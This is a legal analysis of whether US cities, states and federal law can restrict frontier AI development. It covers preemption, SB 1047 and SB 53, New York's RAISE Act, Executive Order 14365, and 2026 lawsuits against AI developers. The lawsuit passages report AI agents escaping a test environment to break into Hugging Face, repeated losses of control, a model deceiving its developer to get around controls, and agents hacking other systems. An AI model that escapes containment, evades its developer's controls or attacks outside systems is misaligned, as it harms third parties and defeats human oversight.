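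Indiana's constitution does impose one limit on the legislature, which cannot pass a special law for one place where a general law could apply. In 2017 legislators put a clause in the state budget that voided Bloomington's plan to annex neighboring land. The city sued, and in 2020 the Indiana Supreme Court struck the clause down as special legislation. This limit is an exception to the state power that Diller calls "absolute", but it would hardly help a city regulate AI, because the legislature could forbid every city to do so.

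A broader bill to limit local power, the Indiana General Assembly's *House Bill No. 1416* (2026), would have barred local rules in any field that certain titles of the state code occupy and let people injured by those rules sue. It died this year, according to the National Coalition for a Civil Right to Counsel's *An Indiana bill that would've created floor preemption dies* (2026). The legislature seems more comfortable removing local power one subject at a time.

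### California's clause on frontier developers

California already blocks some local regulation of the most capable AI. SB 53, its 2025 law requiring safety disclosures and incident reports from frontier developers, overrides any local "rule, regulation, code, ordinance, or other law" adopted on or after January 1, 2025, that is "specifically related to the regulation of frontier developers" with respect to "their management of catastrophic risk". The law covers developers that train models with more than 10^26 operations. A catastrophic risk is roughly the risk that a model contributes to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in one incident involving any of several listed dangers, including help with weapons of mass destruction and a model evading its developer's control.

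San Francisco, where OpenAI and Anthropic have their headquarters, therefore could not adopt the city ban and apply it to them, because the ban would aim to control the same dangers. The city could argue that a ban on deployment forbids a product rather than regulating how a company manages risk, but a court would probably see little difference. San Francisco could also invoke its constitutional home rule. A California charter city's ordinance on a "municipal affair" can prevail over a conflicting state statute, but it would be hard to persuade a judge that disasters on this scale are a municipal affair.

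The clause leaves San Francisco a good deal of other authority.

- It can apply its general laws, such as business taxes, building codes and zoning, to AI companies as it does to others.
- It can regulate businesses that use AI but have never trained a frontier model. In 2024 the city banned software that helps landlords coordinate rents, and that ordinance both predates the cutoff and has nothing to do with catastrophic risk.
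- It can regulate other harms from AI, such as discrimination in hiring, as far as other state and federal laws permit.
- It can decide what its own departments buy. An individual decision not to buy a model is probably safest, because an ordinance that barred purchases from developers with poor safety practices might itself fall within the clause.

### Right-to-compute laws

Other states have gone further by limiting government regulation of computing in general. Montana's Right to Compute Act, signed in April 2025, limits government actions that restrict the private ownership or use of computing resources for lawful purposes. Such restrictions must be "demonstrably necessary and narrowly tailored" to a "compelling government interest". Courts use a similar test, strict scrutiny, for laws that burden fundamental rights, and governments usually fail it.

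A Montana city that banned superintelligence could probably show a compelling interest in preventing mass death, but it would have more trouble showing that the ban was necessary. A ban in one city does little to prevent a catastrophe that could begin anywhere, and a developer could point to narrower measures, such as testing or incident reports. A court would also be unlikely to accept the argument that the act protects only "lawful" purposes and that the city's ordinance makes deployment unlawful. If it did, any government could escape the act by banning whatever it wanted to restrict.

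The act constrains Montana's cities more than its legislature. A later legislature could pass a training ban and exempt it from the act, because one ordinary statute can change another, but a city council can't change a state statute. A right to compute in a state constitution, which New Hampshire legislators proposed, would limit both the legislature and cities.

*State Legislatures Attempt to Restrict Local Governments from Regulating AI* (2026) lists twelve state AI bills in nine states as of late April 2026. It was published by the Local Solutions Support Center (LSSC), a group that opposes what it considers abusive preemption. Five were right-to-compute bills, most of which followed a model from the American Legislative Exchange Council, a conservative policy organization. Most of the five would apply a very high legal standard to any local law, fee, condition or test that restricts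 AI. Two of the other bills would have ended local AI regulation. LSSC listed none of the twelve as enacted, although some could have passed since.

Texas's 2025 AI law, HB 149, displaces local rules on the use of AI systems. That wording clearly covers a city's limits on chatbots. It is less clear whether the law covers limits on training, because a developer training a model is building a system and may not yet be using one.

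| Measure | Effect on cities | Status |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Displaces rules on frontier developers' management of catastrophic risk | Law since 2025 |
| Montana SB 212 | Strict test for limits on private computing | Law since 2025 |
| Texas HB 149 | Displaces local rules on the use of AI systems | Law since 2025, in force from January 2026 |
| New Hampshire HB 1124 | Right to compute | Advancing in late April 2026 |
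| Ohio HB 392, South Carolina H 4657, Virginia HB 1521 | Right to compute | Not enacted by late April 2026 |
| Illinois HB 5221 | Would bar all local AI regulation | Not enacted by late April 2026 |
| New Hampshire CACR 6 | Right to compute, in the state constitution | Failed |
| New Hampshire HB 1725 | Would have barred all local AI regulation | Failed |

### How earlier local bans fared

In May 2019, San Francisco became the first major American city to ban its own use of facial recognition. The ordinance barred the police and other city departments from using the technology or information obtained from it, but did not apply to private businesses. California did not override the ban, but San Francisco police asked outside agencies to run face searches at least five times after it passed.

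Portland, Oregon, went further in 2020. One ordinance covered city bureaus, and another barred private businesses from using facial recognition in places open to the public. Hung notes that the second has exceptions for legal compliance, unlocking personal devices and online interaction. Anyone harmed by a violation can sue for their damages or $1,000 a day, whichever is greater. Indiana's Home Rule Act would probably forbid that remedy. Portland's rule for businesses has lasted, so a local ban on private technology can survive when the state doesn't interfere.

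Two Hawaii counties, however, lost in court after restricting genetically engineered crops. Hawaii County passed its restrictions in 2013. In 2014 Maui voters approved a ban on growing the crops until a study had examined their safety and the county council agreed to lift the ban. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, struck down both measures in November 2016. It held that the federal Plant Protection Act preempted them for experimental crops that the US Department of Agriculture still regulated. For crops that the department had cleared for commercial use, the court held that federal law allowed local rules but Hawaii's own laws on harmful plants preempted them. No state statute expressly forbade the counties to act, but the judges inferred from the breadth of the state's laws that the legislature wanted one set of rules for the whole state. A city that bans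 superintelligence until someone proves it safe could lose for the same reason in a state with detailed AI laws.

In 2015 the Texas legislature overrode the city of Denton's ban on hydraulic fracturing, a method of extracting oil and gas by injecting fluid into rock. It did so even though Denton had home rule and about 59 percent of its voters had approved the ban in November 2014. An industry group and the state's land office sued the day after the vote. In May 2015, before the courts had settled the case, Governor Greg Abbott signed HB 40, which reserved the regulation of oil and gas operations to the state. Cities kept some control over noise, traffic and other activity above ground, provided their rules were commercially reasonable. Denton repealed its ban in June.

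Economic stakes probably explain much of the difference between Portland and Denton. Few Oregon businesses depended on scanning customers' faces, while Texas gas producers wanted to drill wells and had influence in the legislature. Frontier developers would lose little by leaving Bloomington, so Indiana's legislators might ignore a ban there. They would be less likely to ignore a ban in a city where a developer planned to build a large data center.

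### A city's control over itself

Cities have been legally safer when they regulate their own purchases and staff. Bloomington's October ban on license plate readers, for example, forbids city agencies to acquire or operate them, or to request data that other police forces or private companies collect, according to Askins. The mayor had already let the city's contract with the supplier lapse. The city did not restrict private readers, but the state's House Enrolled Act 1150 bars homeowners' associations from operating them.

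A rule about what the city itself buys is safer because it doesn't require power over outsiders, and a company usually has no right to the city's business. State legislatures also tend to leave city purchasing alone, even when they override cities on other matters. Indiana, for example, forbids cities to require energy-saving materials in private buildings but exempts requirements for goods, services and buildings that the city itself will own or use.

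This protection is incomplete because a state can control its cities' purchases too. Three of the bills that LSSC tracked, two in Florida and one in Georgia, would stop local governments from dealing with AI systems under foreign ownership or control. Both Florida bills failed. Courts may also object when a government uses its purchases to punish a company for conduct unrelated to the contract. In *Wisconsin Department of Industry v. Gould* (1986), the Supreme Court held that federal labor law preempted a Wisconsin rule against buying from repeat violators of that law, because the state was trying to regulate the companies, not just choose a supplier.

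Bloomington could still forbid its own departments to buy or run any model trained with more than 10^27 operations. Officials could check compliance by reviewing contracts and the city's own computers, without the monitoring of private activity that worries Thomson. The rule would not affect a private hospital in the city.

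## What have states required of frontier developers, and could their courts order a halt?

A state, unlike a city, needs no permission to regulate a frontier developer. California and New York have both done so, but their laws mostly require disclosure, and neither state forbids a company to train or release a powerful general-purpose model. Both legislatures passed bills that would have banned dangerous releases, but California's governor vetoed one and New York's governor had the other rewritten. Several attorneys general and a group of nonprofits have since gone to court under much older laws. Some of them want a judge to order a halt, which no legislature has enacted.

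### SB 1047 and the power to block a release

California's legislature passed SB 1047 in August 2024. The bill covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and over $100 million of computing to train, along with some expensive modified versions. Before it could lawfully begin training, a developer would have needed protections against theft, a way to shut the model down completely, and a written safety protocol.

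The bill also would have barred developers from releasing a model that posed an "unreasonable risk" of causing or materially enabling a critical harm. Such harms included mass casualties from a biological weapon and cyberattacks on critical infrastructure that did at least $500 million in damage. The attorney general could have asked a court to block the release. If a violation caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety, the penalty could have reached 10 percent of the cost of the training computation for a first violation and 30 percent for later ones. For computation that cost $1 billion, those maximums would have been $100 million and $300 million.

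Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on September 29, 2024. He objected that a law aimed only at the largest models could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialized models might be just as dangerous. He wrote that a California-only approach might well be warranted, especially if Congress did nothing, and he did not say that the state lacked the power to act.

### What SB 53 requires

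Exactly a year later, Newsom signed SB 53, which took effect on January 1, 2026. It keeps the threshold of 10^26 operations but drops the cost test. It places the heaviest duties on large frontier developers, defined as those that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year.

A large developer must publish and follow a framework explaining how it assesses and manages catastrophic risk. Every frontier developer must publish a report when it releases a new frontier model and tell the state's Office of Emergency Services about critical safety incidents within 15 days. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours. The law also protects employees who report serious dangers. Only the attorney general can sue for the penalty, which applies to large developers and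 is at most $1 million per violation.

SB 53 does not let the state stop a training run or block a release. The nearest thing to a ban is a company's duty to follow its own framework. If a company promises in its framework not to release a model above some risk level without certain safeguards, releasing one without them breaks the law. But the company decides what to promise and can later weaken the promise, as long as it publishes the revised framework and its reasons for the change within 30 days.

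The duty to report critical safety incidents is also limited. Losing control of a model counts as an incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. A model deceiving its developer to get around the developer's controls also counts, but only if this shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. So a developer might not have to report an AI agent's attack on another company's servers if nobody was hurt.

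### How New York's release ban disappeared

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025. That version barred large developers from deploying a frontier model if doing so would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. It defined critical harm as at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion in damage, from certain causes. Training didn't count as deployment, so a company could have built such a model but could not have released it. The maximum penalty was $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones.

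Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill on December 19, 2025, but only after legislators agreed to amend it. In her signing memorandum, she complained of "broad compliance obligations on large-scale models without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). National Law Review's *New York's RAISE Act* (2026) notes that the text she signed still had the legislature's thresholds. Its ban on unreasonably risky releases remained in the statute for about three months, until Hochul signed the amendments that removed it on March 27, 2026.

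New York's amended RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. It copies California's two tiers, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations*, so a revenue test replaces the original test based on computing costs. Large developers must "implement, publish, and adhere to" safety frameworks, according to Davis Polk's *New York joins California*. Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* says the act covers models developed, deployed or operating in New York, so a California company can't avoid it just by training its models elsewhere. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* puts the maximum penalty at $1 million per violation, though the governor's December announcement had given a maximum of $3 million for repeat violations.

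| | SB 1047 (California) | SB 53 (California) | RAISE as passed | RAISE as amended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main threshold | 10^26 operations and $100 million in computing | 10^26 operations; more duties above $500 million in revenue | 10^26 operations and $100 million in computing | 10^26 operations; more duties above $500 million in revenue |
| Incident reports | 72 hours | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are at risk | 72 hours | 72 hours |
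| Limit on training | Safeguards required first | None | None | None |
| Limit on release | Ban if risk is unreasonable | Only what the company's own framework promises | Ban if risk is unreasonable | Only what the company's own framework promises |
| Maximum penalty | 10% of training computation cost, then 30% | $1 million per violation | $10 million, then $30 million | $1 million per violation, possibly more for repeats |
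| Status | Vetoed September 2024 | In force since January 2026 | Replaced March 2026 | In force from January 2027 |

New York's law could become stricter over time because it gives the state's Department of Financial Services broad power to write and enforce rules. But the department probably couldn't use this power to bring back the release ban. In *Boreali v. Axelrod* (1987), New York's highest court struck down a state health council's limits on indoor smoking because the council had made a policy choice that belonged to the legislature. A release ban would be even more vulnerable, since the legislature considered one and took it out.

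### Bills to forbid development outright

No state appears to have banned training general-purpose AI above a set level of capability or computing power, and no bill to ban superintelligence outright seems to have reached a governor. The state moratorium bills that drew the most attention in 2026 would have paused data center construction, which is an issue of land use and electricity.

States have been more willing to ban development for a particular purpose. Texas's HB 149 forbids anyone to develop or deploy an AI system with the intent of encouraging suicide, violence or crime. Tennessee's SB 1493, as introduced, went further and would have made it a felony to knowingly train AI to provide emotional support or act as a companion. It doesn't appear to have become law in that form. These measures suggest that legislators see no basic obstacle to regulating how developers build a model. But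 the Texas law depends on the developer's intent, and the training ban would apply regardless of intent.

### California's suit over the Hugging Face attack

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped an environment that was supposed to be isolated and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened an investigation, and his office served OpenAI with a subpoena in late September (California Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI*, 2026). On November 16 he sued OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court.

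The state's case is mostly about how OpenAI tests its models. According to the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, the attack involved hundreds of agents and lasted about two and a half days, and OpenAI learned of it only days later, when Hugging Face told the company. The complaint alleges that OpenAI deliberately removed safeguards from experimental models, ran them in an environment with known flaws, and missed or ignored signs of escape in the preceding weeks. It says OpenAI has admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. It also accuses the company of misleading customers and the public about its precautions, and of obstructing the investigation.

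The complaint's title cites two statutes, neither of which is SB 53. The first is California's unfair competition law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. The second lets public officials sue to end a public nuisance, which is an unreasonable interference with the health, safety or property of a whole community. Bonta wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from them, according to Boone (2026) in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*. He also wants civil penalties, which under the unfair competition law can reach $2,500 per violation.

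OpenAI has publicly said that the suit singles it out for a problem that every major AI lab has identified. Its spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, told Boone that since the attack the company had published technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards, and created a framework for spotting agents that depart from instructions. These steps might persuade a judge that an order is less urgent. Pointing to competitors with the same problem is a weaker defense, because a state can usually sue one offender first.

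The complaint doesn't treat AI development as wrongful in itself. It praises AI's potential in medicine and science, but says that AI can achieve this only if companies develop it safely. Even so, an order could slow OpenAI a great deal. If a judge barred the company from testing its most capable models until it could reliably contain them, development would stop for as long as it couldn't.

### The suit to stop frontier development

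Four days before Bonta sued, the consumer advocacy group Public Citizen and three other nonprofits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in the same court. Their suit goes much further than Bonta's by seeking an order barring the companies from further development of products like ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026).

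The nonprofits also rely on the unfair competition law, and they argue that the companies' conduct is a public nuisance. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026), an account on a site that tracks AI incidents, lists five practices that the complaint calls unlawful:

- using AI to build more capable AI, a process known as recursive self-improvement
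- trying to create AGI or superintelligence
- putting advanced models into use when they could cause a catastrophe
- putting models into use that break into other people's computers
- putting models into use that their developers may be unable to contain

The hacking claim is the strongest legally, because breaking into computers is already a crime. But California's main computer crime statute requires that a person act knowingly, and the companies will say they never knew what their agents were doing. No statute forbids building superintelligence, so the plaintiffs would have to persuade a judge that building it is unfair or a nuisance.

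Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) takes much of its evidence from the defendants. It cites Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who has put the chance that AI's future goes "really, really badly" at about 25 percent. It also quotes Sam Altman saying in 2015 that AI would probably "lead to the end of the world". Altman's remark is the weaker evidence because it is over a decade old and he was not yet OpenAI's chief executive. The complaint also cites recent incidents, including an attempt to hack a university's digital library and a false report that an AI model sent to the Philadelphia police.

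Meta declined to comment on the suit, and the other defendants did not immediately respond to Reuters, according to its report in Claims Journal. The courts do not appear to have ruled in either California case by early December.

### Florida and eight other states

Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, had made a similar request before anyone in California did. In June he sued OpenAI for deceptive practices, negligence and public nuisance, mostly because of ChatGPT's effects on users (Walker and Lotz, 2026, *Florida asks for order to halt ChatGPT development*). In September a federal judge sent the case back to state court (Dickerson, 2026, *Judge sends Fla. OpenAI, Altman suit back to state court*). Later that month Uthmeier asked for a temporary injunction to stop OpenAI from developing new models without independent safety guardrails. He argued in the motion that OpenAI had publicly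 endorsed such limits and had "asked the government to tie them to the mast" (Stan, 2026, *Stop calling it safe*).

OpenAI said after the filing that it had paused training its most capable models until it had more safeguards. A voluntary pause doesn't end a case, because the company could resume at any time, but it makes an emergency harder to show. The motion was still pending on November 13.

In October, Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia sued OpenAI separately, mainly over harm to ChatGPT's users. Some of the suits also seek to restrict self-improving models unless OpenAI can show that the models are aligned with human values, according to Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026). A complaint about a chatbot's bad medical advice doesn't obviously justify that restriction, so a judge might well grant the consumer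 protections and refuse the rest. In Montana, OpenAI could also argue that the state's Right to Compute Act limits court orders that the attorney general requests.

### What a plaintiff must prove in California

The unfair competition law lets a court stop anyone who "engages, has engaged, or proposes to engage" in unfair competition, so a plaintiff doesn't have to wait for the next incident. But because an injunction is meant to prevent future harm, the plaintiff must show that the practice is likely to continue or recur. Bonta's figure of more than 80 losses of control would help him show this.

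Since 2004, private plaintiffs, unlike the attorney general, have had to show that they lost money or property because of the practice they are challenging. In *California Medical Association v. Aetna* (2023), the state's Supreme Court held that an organization can meet this test if it diverted staff time to respond to a practice that threatened its mission, provided it wasn't just preparing to sue. Public Citizen and its partners will probably have to rely on that decision. They will also face a rule that a private person can sue over a public nuisance only if it injured them in some special way. They may argue that they are using nuisance only to show unfair competition, and the defendants will call that a way around the rule.

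A plaintiff claiming public nuisance must prove a substantial and unreasonable interference that affects a considerable number of people. California's courts have applied this test broadly. In *People v. ConAgra* (2017), a state appeals court held paint companies liable for promoting lead paint for use inside homes while knowing it was dangerous. Other states are more cautious. In 2021, Oklahoma's Supreme Court reversed a $465 million judgment against the opioid maker Johnson & Johnson, partly because it thought that using nuisance law this way would have judges making policy in place of the legislature.

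The Hugging Face attack fits nuisance law better than the paint and pill cases do, because those cases involved products that the makers had sold and no longer controlled. OpenAI's agents were running on the company's own systems when they attacked, which is closer to a factory leaking chemicals into a river.

A judge deciding whether to issue an order before trial must also weigh the plaintiff's chance of winning against the harm each side would suffer in the meantime. A strong showing on one factor can make up for a weaker showing on the other. Where a statute authorizes injunctions and the government shows that it will probably win, California courts presume that the harm to the public outweighs the harm to the defendant, unless the defendant shows that it would suffer grave or irreparable harm. Bonta could invoke this presumption, but the nonprofits could not. The nonprofits would also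 normally have to post a bond, from which the state is exempt, to cover the companies' losses if the order turned out to be wrong. Because the order would cover five companies that spend billions of dollars on AI, the nonprofits might be unable to afford the bond.

### Why judges hesitate to stop an industry

The companies' simplest argument will be that California has already decided how to regulate them. The legislature chose disclosure in SB 53, and the governor vetoed a bill that could have blocked releases. Under *Cel-Tech v. Los Angeles Cellular* (1999), a court can't use the unfair competition law to condemn conduct that the legislature has permitted. But the court in that case also distinguished permitting conduct from merely failing to prohibit it. No provision of SB 53 allows developers to build whatever they like as long as they file the right reports, and courts give little weight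 to failed bills. So this argument probably wouldn't defeat the suits, though it might make a judge reluctant to go much beyond what the legislature did.

Judges also worry about writing and supervising the order. A company must be able to tell what an injunction forbids, and an order not to "develop superintelligence" would have the same definitional problem as Bloomington's ordinance. A limit of 10^27 operations would be clearer, but a judge would have to choose the number with no statute to rely on. California courts sometimes decline to grant relief under the unfair competition law for similar reasons. In *Alvarado v. Selma Convalescent Hospital* (2007), an appeals court refused to enforce nursing-home staffing levels because it would have had to do a regulatory agency's work.

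The cost of a halt is another reason a court might refuse to order one. In *Boomer v. Atlantic Cement* (1970), New York's highest court agreed that a cement plant's dust and vibration were a nuisance to its neighbors. But it let the plant keep running if the company paid them permanent damages, because closing it would have sacrificed an investment of more than $45 million and over 300 jobs. A freeze on frontier AI would cost vastly more, and would delay whatever medical and scientific benefits the next models bring. It would also bind only the five companies that the nonprofits sued, so a judge could reasonably doubt that it would make anyone safer while Chinese developers and other American ones were free to continue.

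### The plaintiffs' best answer

The nonprofits reply in their complaint that "No other industry is allowed to treat its own development of unsafe products" as inevitable. That is a fair moral argument, but their best legal argument is probably that damages would be inadequate. Courts prefer damages to injunctions when damages can repair the harm, as in *Boomer*. Irreplaceable Education Fund cites Anthropic's securities filing, in which the company warned that a catastrophic AI incident could be too large for the whole insurance industry to underwrite. If so, nobody could pay for the harm afterward, and prevention would be the only remedy.

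The plaintiffs still have to show that the harm is likely enough. Courts have traditionally stopped a threatened nuisance only when it was close to certain. But in *Village of Wilsonville v. SCA Services* (1981), the Illinois Supreme Court closed a chemical waste site before it had poisoned anyone, because serious injury was highly probable. One justice wrote separately that a lower probability should be enough when the possible harm is more severe. By that standard, Amodei's 25 percent would be far more than enough if a judge accepted it as evidence rather than a guess, but California's courts don't have to follow a separate opinion from another state.

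California's courts have also helped to shut down most of an industry. In the nineteenth century, gold miners in the Sierra Nevada used jets of water to wash away whole hillsides, and the debris buried farms and choked rivers downstream. In 1884 a federal court in California ordered one group of companies to stop dumping debris. Later that year, in *People v. Gold Run Ditch and Mining Company*, the state's Supreme Court upheld a similar order requested by the attorney general. The miners lost despite arguing that their industry was important and the practice long established. Neither court banned gold mining, but most companies had no affordable way to keep debris out of the rivers, so much of the industry closed. In 1893 Congress let some of it resume where dams could hold back the debris.

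*Gold Run* supports Bonta's suit better than the nonprofits'. As in that case, he is asking a court to make a company contain what it produces after an escape has already harmed someone else. The nonprofits want to stop the work itself, largely because of harms that have not happened yet. If they won, the order could reach further than a training ban in any one state. An injunction binds the company and the people who run it, and four of the five developers have their headquarters in California. Moving a training run to Texas would not by itself free those four from the order. The companies would then argue that one state's court was regulating the whole country's AI.

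## Does existing federal law or a presidential order already block state limits?

As of early December 2026, no federal law generally stops a state from forbidding large training runs or the sale of very large models. In December 2025 President Donald Trump ordered federal agencies to oppose state AI laws, but an executive order can't override a state law, and the agencies have done much less than he asked. Existing federal law could still block a state ban in particular cases. The threat of losing federal money may also discourage some states from passing limits that would survive in court.

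### Federal statutes that could apply

No federal statute expressly bars states from restricting AI in general, and in July 2025 the Senate voted down the clause that came closest to doing so. But federal laws on other subjects contain preemption clauses, and some of these could cover a product that contains AI.

With medical devices, for example, a 1976 federal law forbids states to impose safety requirements "different from, or in addition to" the federal ones. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the Supreme Court used that law to block a suit over a heart catheter that the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had approved after its most thorough review. In an earlier case, the Court had allowed a suit over a pacemaker that the FDA had cleared only because it resembled older ones. Most AI medical devices have reached the market by this easier route. So a sales ban in Indiana might have to exempt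 a few approved devices that contain a very large model, but it would still cover the general-purpose model that a hospital uses for paperwork.

Section 230 of the Communications Act overrides state laws that treat an online service as the publisher of information that someone else provided. It probably wouldn't protect a developer from a sales ban. The developer's own model writes the answers, so it is hard to describe them as someone else's information. Justice Neil Gorsuch raised this point during argument in *Gonzalez v. Google* in 2023. A sales ban also doesn't depend on what the model writes. In *HomeAway v. Santa Monica* (2019), the Ninth Circuit let a California city penalize rental websites for processing bookings of unregistered homes, because the city was regulating the transactions and not the listings. Section 230 would be a better defense for a website that hosts model weights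 posted by another company. If Indiana fined the host, the host could argue that the state was punishing it for publishing another company's information.

Federal export controls let the Commerce Department restrict the transfer of technology abroad. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a rule controlling exports of some model weights trained with more than 10^26 operations, and the Trump administration abandoned it that May. Even if such a rule were in force, a developer could comply with both it and a Texas training ban by not training the model in Texas. The developer would therefore have to argue that the ban obstructs a federal purpose, such as keeping American AI ahead of China's, and find that purpose in a statute.

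The case for field preemption is even weaker. Courts infer it from very thorough federal regulation or a dominant federal interest. A federal commission licenses and inspects nuclear reactors, but no federal agency licenses the training of frontier models. The National AI Initiative Act of 2020 coordinates federal research and funding, but it doesn't restrict what private developers may build.

### Why Congress's silence helps the states

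Courts use the presumption against preemption to interpret federal statutes, so it matters most when a statute is ambiguous. With no federal AI statute to interpret, a state defending a training ban would hardly need the presumption. Anyone challenging the ban would first have to find a federal law that it contradicts.

Under the Supreme Court's reasoning in *Puerto Rico Department of Consumer Affairs v. Isla Petroleum* (1988), Congress's failure to regulate frontier models doesn't stop Texas from doing so. After federal price controls on oil products ended, Puerto Rico limited gasoline wholesalers' profits. Oil companies argued that Congress had chosen a free market, much as AI companies might argue that Congress has deliberately left AI development free. The Court rejected the argument because federal preemption must rest on a statute or constitutional provision. Congress could have forbidden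 local price controls when it ended the federal ones, but it hadn't.

The presumption against preemption would help the state more if a developer relied on an older statute. It is weaker, though, in areas that the federal government has long regulated. In *United States v. Locke* (2000), the Court refused to apply it to Washington State's rules for oil tankers because of the long federal role in shipping. A developer would probably compare AI to interstate communications, and the state would describe its ban as an ordinary public safety law.

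### What Trump ordered

On December 11, 2025, Trump signed Executive Order 14365, published in the Federal Register as *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025). Its stated policy is to sustain American dominance in AI "through a minimally burdensome national policy framework". Trump argued that fifty sets of rules are hard to comply with, especially for start-ups, that some states force companies to build ideological bias into their models, and that some regulate conduct outside their borders. He also argued that the United States is in a race with its adversaries.

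| Task | Responsible | Due | Result by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Create a task force to challenge state AI laws | Attorney general | January 10 | Created January 9; the Justice Department has since joined one suit and backed another |
| Publish a list of "onerous" state laws | Commerce Department | March 11 | Missed the deadline; apparently still unpublished |
| Deny some broadband money to states on the list | Commerce Department | March 11 | No final policy |
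| Consider AI conditions on other discretionary grants | All agencies | No date | No known loss of funds |
| Consider a federal reporting standard that preempts state ones | Federal Communications Commission (FCC) | 90 days after the list | Waiting on the list |
| Explain when the ban on deceptive practices preempts state AI laws | Federal Trade Commission (FTC) | March 11 | Proposed in July, not final |
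| Recommend a preemption statute to Congress | White House advisers | No date | Four-page framework in March |

The Commerce Department's list was supposed to guide much of the rest of the order. It had to include at least laws that make AI models "alter their truthful outputs" and laws that may compel disclosures in violation of the Constitution. A training ban does neither, but the department could still list it as onerous because it would be much more than minimally burdensome.

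Trump told his advisers not to propose preempting otherwise lawful state rules on child safety, on state governments' own use of AI, or on "AI compute and data center infrastructure", apart from general permitting reforms. A state pause on building data centers seems to fit the last category. A training ban may not, because it limits how a company uses its computers rather than where it puts them. These exceptions apply only to the recommendation to Congress, so they don't stop the task force from suing over a law in one of those categories.

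The Justice Department created the task force on time, in a January 9 memo that it referred S&P Global to. But Axios' *Trump's missed AI deadlines* (2026) reported in late April that other agencies had neither completed nor publicly announced three tasks due on March 11, including the list. A White House official promised more progress in the coming weeks and months. Dille's *Justice Department creates new task force to police AI misuse* (2026) reported that the department formed another AI task force in November, this one to coordinate its criminal and civil enforcement involving AI.

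State legislators don't seem to have been deterred much. ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026), an Associated Press story, reports that they introduced more AI bills in 2026 than in 2025, and that Republicans sponsored some of them. Illinois legislators almost unanimously passed a bill that would require developers of the largest models to hire an independent auditor. The White House may have had more influence by persuading legislators privately. Axios reported that White House officials had been calling legislators in Republican states to get them to change bills the White House disliked.

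### Why an order can't displace a state law

An executive order is mainly an instruction from the president to federal officials, and it is not one of the kinds of law that the Supremacy Clause places above state law. An order can sometimes legally bind those outside the federal government, but only if the president is using a power that the Constitution or Congress has granted.

The Supreme Court applied this limit to President George W. Bush in *Medellín v. Texas* (2008). An international court had ruled that the United States must review the convictions of certain Mexican nationals. Bush directed state courts to comply, but Texas refused. The Court sided with Texas because no treaty or statute authorized the president to override the state's procedural rules. In *Kansas v. Garcia* (2020), the Court said that the Supremacy Clause gives priority to federal laws, "not the criminal law enforcement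 priorities or preferences of federal officers". Trump's preference for light AI regulation therefore doesn't preempt state laws by itself.

*Legal Issues Raised by the Proposed Executive Order on AI Preemption* (Bullock, 2025), written for the Institute for Law and AI, a legal research group, makes the same basic point about a leaked draft that had the same main tasks as the order Trump signed. It also notes that the draft didn't claim to preempt state law directly. After the signing, Alan Butler, who runs the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a privacy and civil liberties group, wrote that "the president does not have the authority to 'eliminate' state laws" (quoted in Broadband Breakfast, *EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws*, 2026). Butler is right about the law, but his objection applies better to how people talked about the order than to its text,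 which tells agencies to act "consistent with applicable law".

The administration has a good legal defense of at least one part of the order. The federal government may ask a court to strike down a state law that it considers unconstitutional or preempted, as it did with Arizona's immigration law, and Trump needs no new statute to tell his lawyers to do this. They still need a winning argument, and Bullock expected them to find "slim pickings" until there was more federal regulation to enforce or the states regulated more heavily. He thought the commerce argument would probably fail against the laws the draft named, and he pointed out that companies could bring any strong preemption claim themselves.

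State AI laws remain enforceable until a court or Congress intervenes, as the law firm ZwillGen advised in *Trump Executive Order Targets State AI Laws* (2025), a week after Trump signed the order. California can therefore penalize a large frontier developer for violating SB 53 today, and the developer could not use the order as a defense.

### When an agency's rule can preempt

An agency has more power to block state limits than the president acting alone, because a valid federal regulation counts as federal law. In *Fidelity Federal v. de la Cuesta* (1982), the Supreme Court let a federal banking regulator override California's limits on a common mortgage clause. Congress had given the regulator broad authority over savings and loan associations, and the regulator had adopted a binding rule that clearly conflicted with the state's.

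Courts give much less weight to an agency's mere announcement that federal law preempts state law. In *Wyeth v. Levine* (2009), the FDA had declared in the introduction to a drug-labeling rule that federal law blocked certain state lawsuits. The Supreme Court gave that declaration no weight and upheld the verdict for a musician who had lost her arm after a drug injection. Since *Loper Bright v. Raimondo* (2024), courts also decide for themselves how much authority a statute gives an agency. They no longer defer to an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute.

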